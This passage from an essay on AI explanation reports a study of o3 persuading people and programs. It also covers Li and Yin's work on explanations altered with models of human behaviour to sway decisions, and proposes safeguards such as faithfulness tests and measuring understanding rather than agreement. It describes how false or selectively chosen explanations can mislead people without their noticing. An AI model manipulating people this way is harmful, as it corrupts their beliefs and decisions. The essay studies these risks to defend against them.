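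Sometimes the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. At other times this was hidden, and the persuader had to ask or guess. The targets were a program that made only rational choices, people who played a role with assigned values, and people who acted on their own values:

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
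| Rational program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |

When it had to discover the target's state of mind, o3 did no better than chance at persuading the rational program. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. The same approach worked about half the time on human role-players whose knowledge and values were hidden, even though o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. It succeeded with them more often than human persuaders did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

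Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion does not require planning around a listener's mental states. People volunteer information, and some may respond to rhetoric or to the number of arguments. The rational program was also harder to persuade because it kept its first choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, while people could go along with the persuader without losing anything. The role-players almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, so their decisions were not simply errors.

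The evidence from human targets is limited. The researchers excluded many games because the target's first choice did not match the values assigned to them or inferred from a survey, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. The version of o3 they tested is from April 2025, so later models may be better at finding out what a listener thinks.

The results suggest that an explicit explainee model matters more for explanation when a badly chosen fact can mislead the listener, as in the game with the rational program, than when listeners say what confuses them and extra information does no harm. In that game, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 65% when it could see the target's knowledge and values, so it was evidently much better at using such information than at collecting it. It might therefore help to build the explainee model separately and give it to the language model.

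However, a persuader succeeds when the listener makes a particular choice, while a teacher succeeds when the listener's beliefs become more accurate. A teacher in this game would describe all three proposals, and the rational target would then choose B, which counts as a failure in the game. A high score is therefore not evidence that o3 would explain well.

### The same method can support a false belief

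A model of the explainee helps an explainer lead that person to a chosen belief, whether or not the belief is true. Bayesian Teaching, for instance, works with any target inference a developer sets.

Consider again the reader who gives "flagpole", the network's actual answer, a prior of 0.20. Suppose the explainer can choose from three saliency maps, two of them false:

| Map | Accurate? | Likelihood if "flagpole" | Likelihood if "barn" | Posterior for "flagpole" |
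|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the weathervane | Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Centred on the barn door | No | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Spread evenly over the picture | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

An explainer meant to make the explainee predict "flagpole" shows the map of the weathervane, while one meant to make the explainee predict "barn" shows the map of the door. Both use the same explainee model and the same calculation, and a more accurate model would make both more effective. In the photograph experiments, the method steered people towards the network's actual output because the researchers had set that output as the target.

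Li and Yin (2024) demonstrated both uses with real people in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They trained models to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendations and feature attributions, then used these models to alter the attributions. Participants judged people's incomes, the risk that defendants would reoffend, and whether texts were biased or toxic.

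Explanations altered to help people led to more accurate decisions than LIME or SHAP in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where people were already more than 80% accurate. Explanations altered to harm made decisions significantly less fair to particular groups on at least one measure in three tasks, and their effect on toxicity judgements was marginal.

Participants' ratings of altered and ordinary explanations, including ratings of usefulness and transparency, did not differ significantly, whatever the aim of the alteration. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The evidence for that is somewhat weaker than they suggest, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and was not asked whether it had been altered. Still, the result is a good reason not to use satisfaction ratings to check for manipulation.

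The researchers designed the helpful explanations to influence people's decisions, not to describe what had driven the AI's output. Someone who decides better because of such an explanation may still form a false mental model of the AI. That could hurt her later, when she has to judge the AI on a case for which nobody has adjusted the explanation.

### Which safeguards would help?

Li and Yin call for better protection of data about how people interact with AI, and for teaching people about explanations before they rely on them, but they tested neither measure. Protecting existing data would probably achieve little by itself, because each of their models needed data from only 42 to 80 people, and someone with harmful aims could collect that much themselves. Teaching people to read feature attributions might help them notice an implausible one, but not a false one that looks plausible.

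Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is confident in its recommendation and its reasoning. This would prevent some persuasive explanations of wrong answers, but not when the AI is confident and wrong, as classifiers can be on natural adversarial images.

A more direct safeguard is to restrict the explainer to faithful explanations. In the barn example, this would rule out both false maps. An explainer that wanted the reader to predict "barn" could then do no better than show her nothing and leave her at 0.20. But the test of faithfulness has to be strict. Li and Yin required their altered explanations to support the AI's actual recommendation, and the harmful ones met that requirement. A stricter test would check each explanation against the target system itself, but the reader usually has no access to it.

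Even a strict test would not stop an explainer from misleading people by choosing which true statements to give them. In the policy game, both facts that lead the target to choose A are true. In the 2021 photograph experiment, many of the random sets of examples were misleading, although every photograph was genuine. Buçinca and colleagues report that their AI gave true facts to support every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

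It is therefore also necessary to **measure understanding separately from agreement**. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two explainers have these effects on people:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 77% |
| Explainer B | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% | 86% |

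A developer who looked only at agreement would choose explainer A, even though people make better decisions with explainer B. With A, people would have done better still by accepting every answer.

Correct decisions show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases, but not whether they understand it. To test understanding, Kim and colleagues propose a version of forward simulation in which people predict the model's outputs on new inputs after the conversation. For example, someone who has learned from a language model what kinds of answers it rates highly should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly. Merely coming to like the model would not improve their predictions.

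If the AI is right in every test case, people who know the subject and trust the AI blindly will score perfectly. If the questions cover only what the explainer chose to mention, they will not reveal what it left out. In the policy game, a target who had switched to A could correctly repeat both facts in its favour, but a question about the effects of B would show that the target had never heard the case for B, the better option. Someone other than the explainer should write the questions, because an explainer that knows them in advance can teach people the answers and leave their other misconceptions uncorrected.
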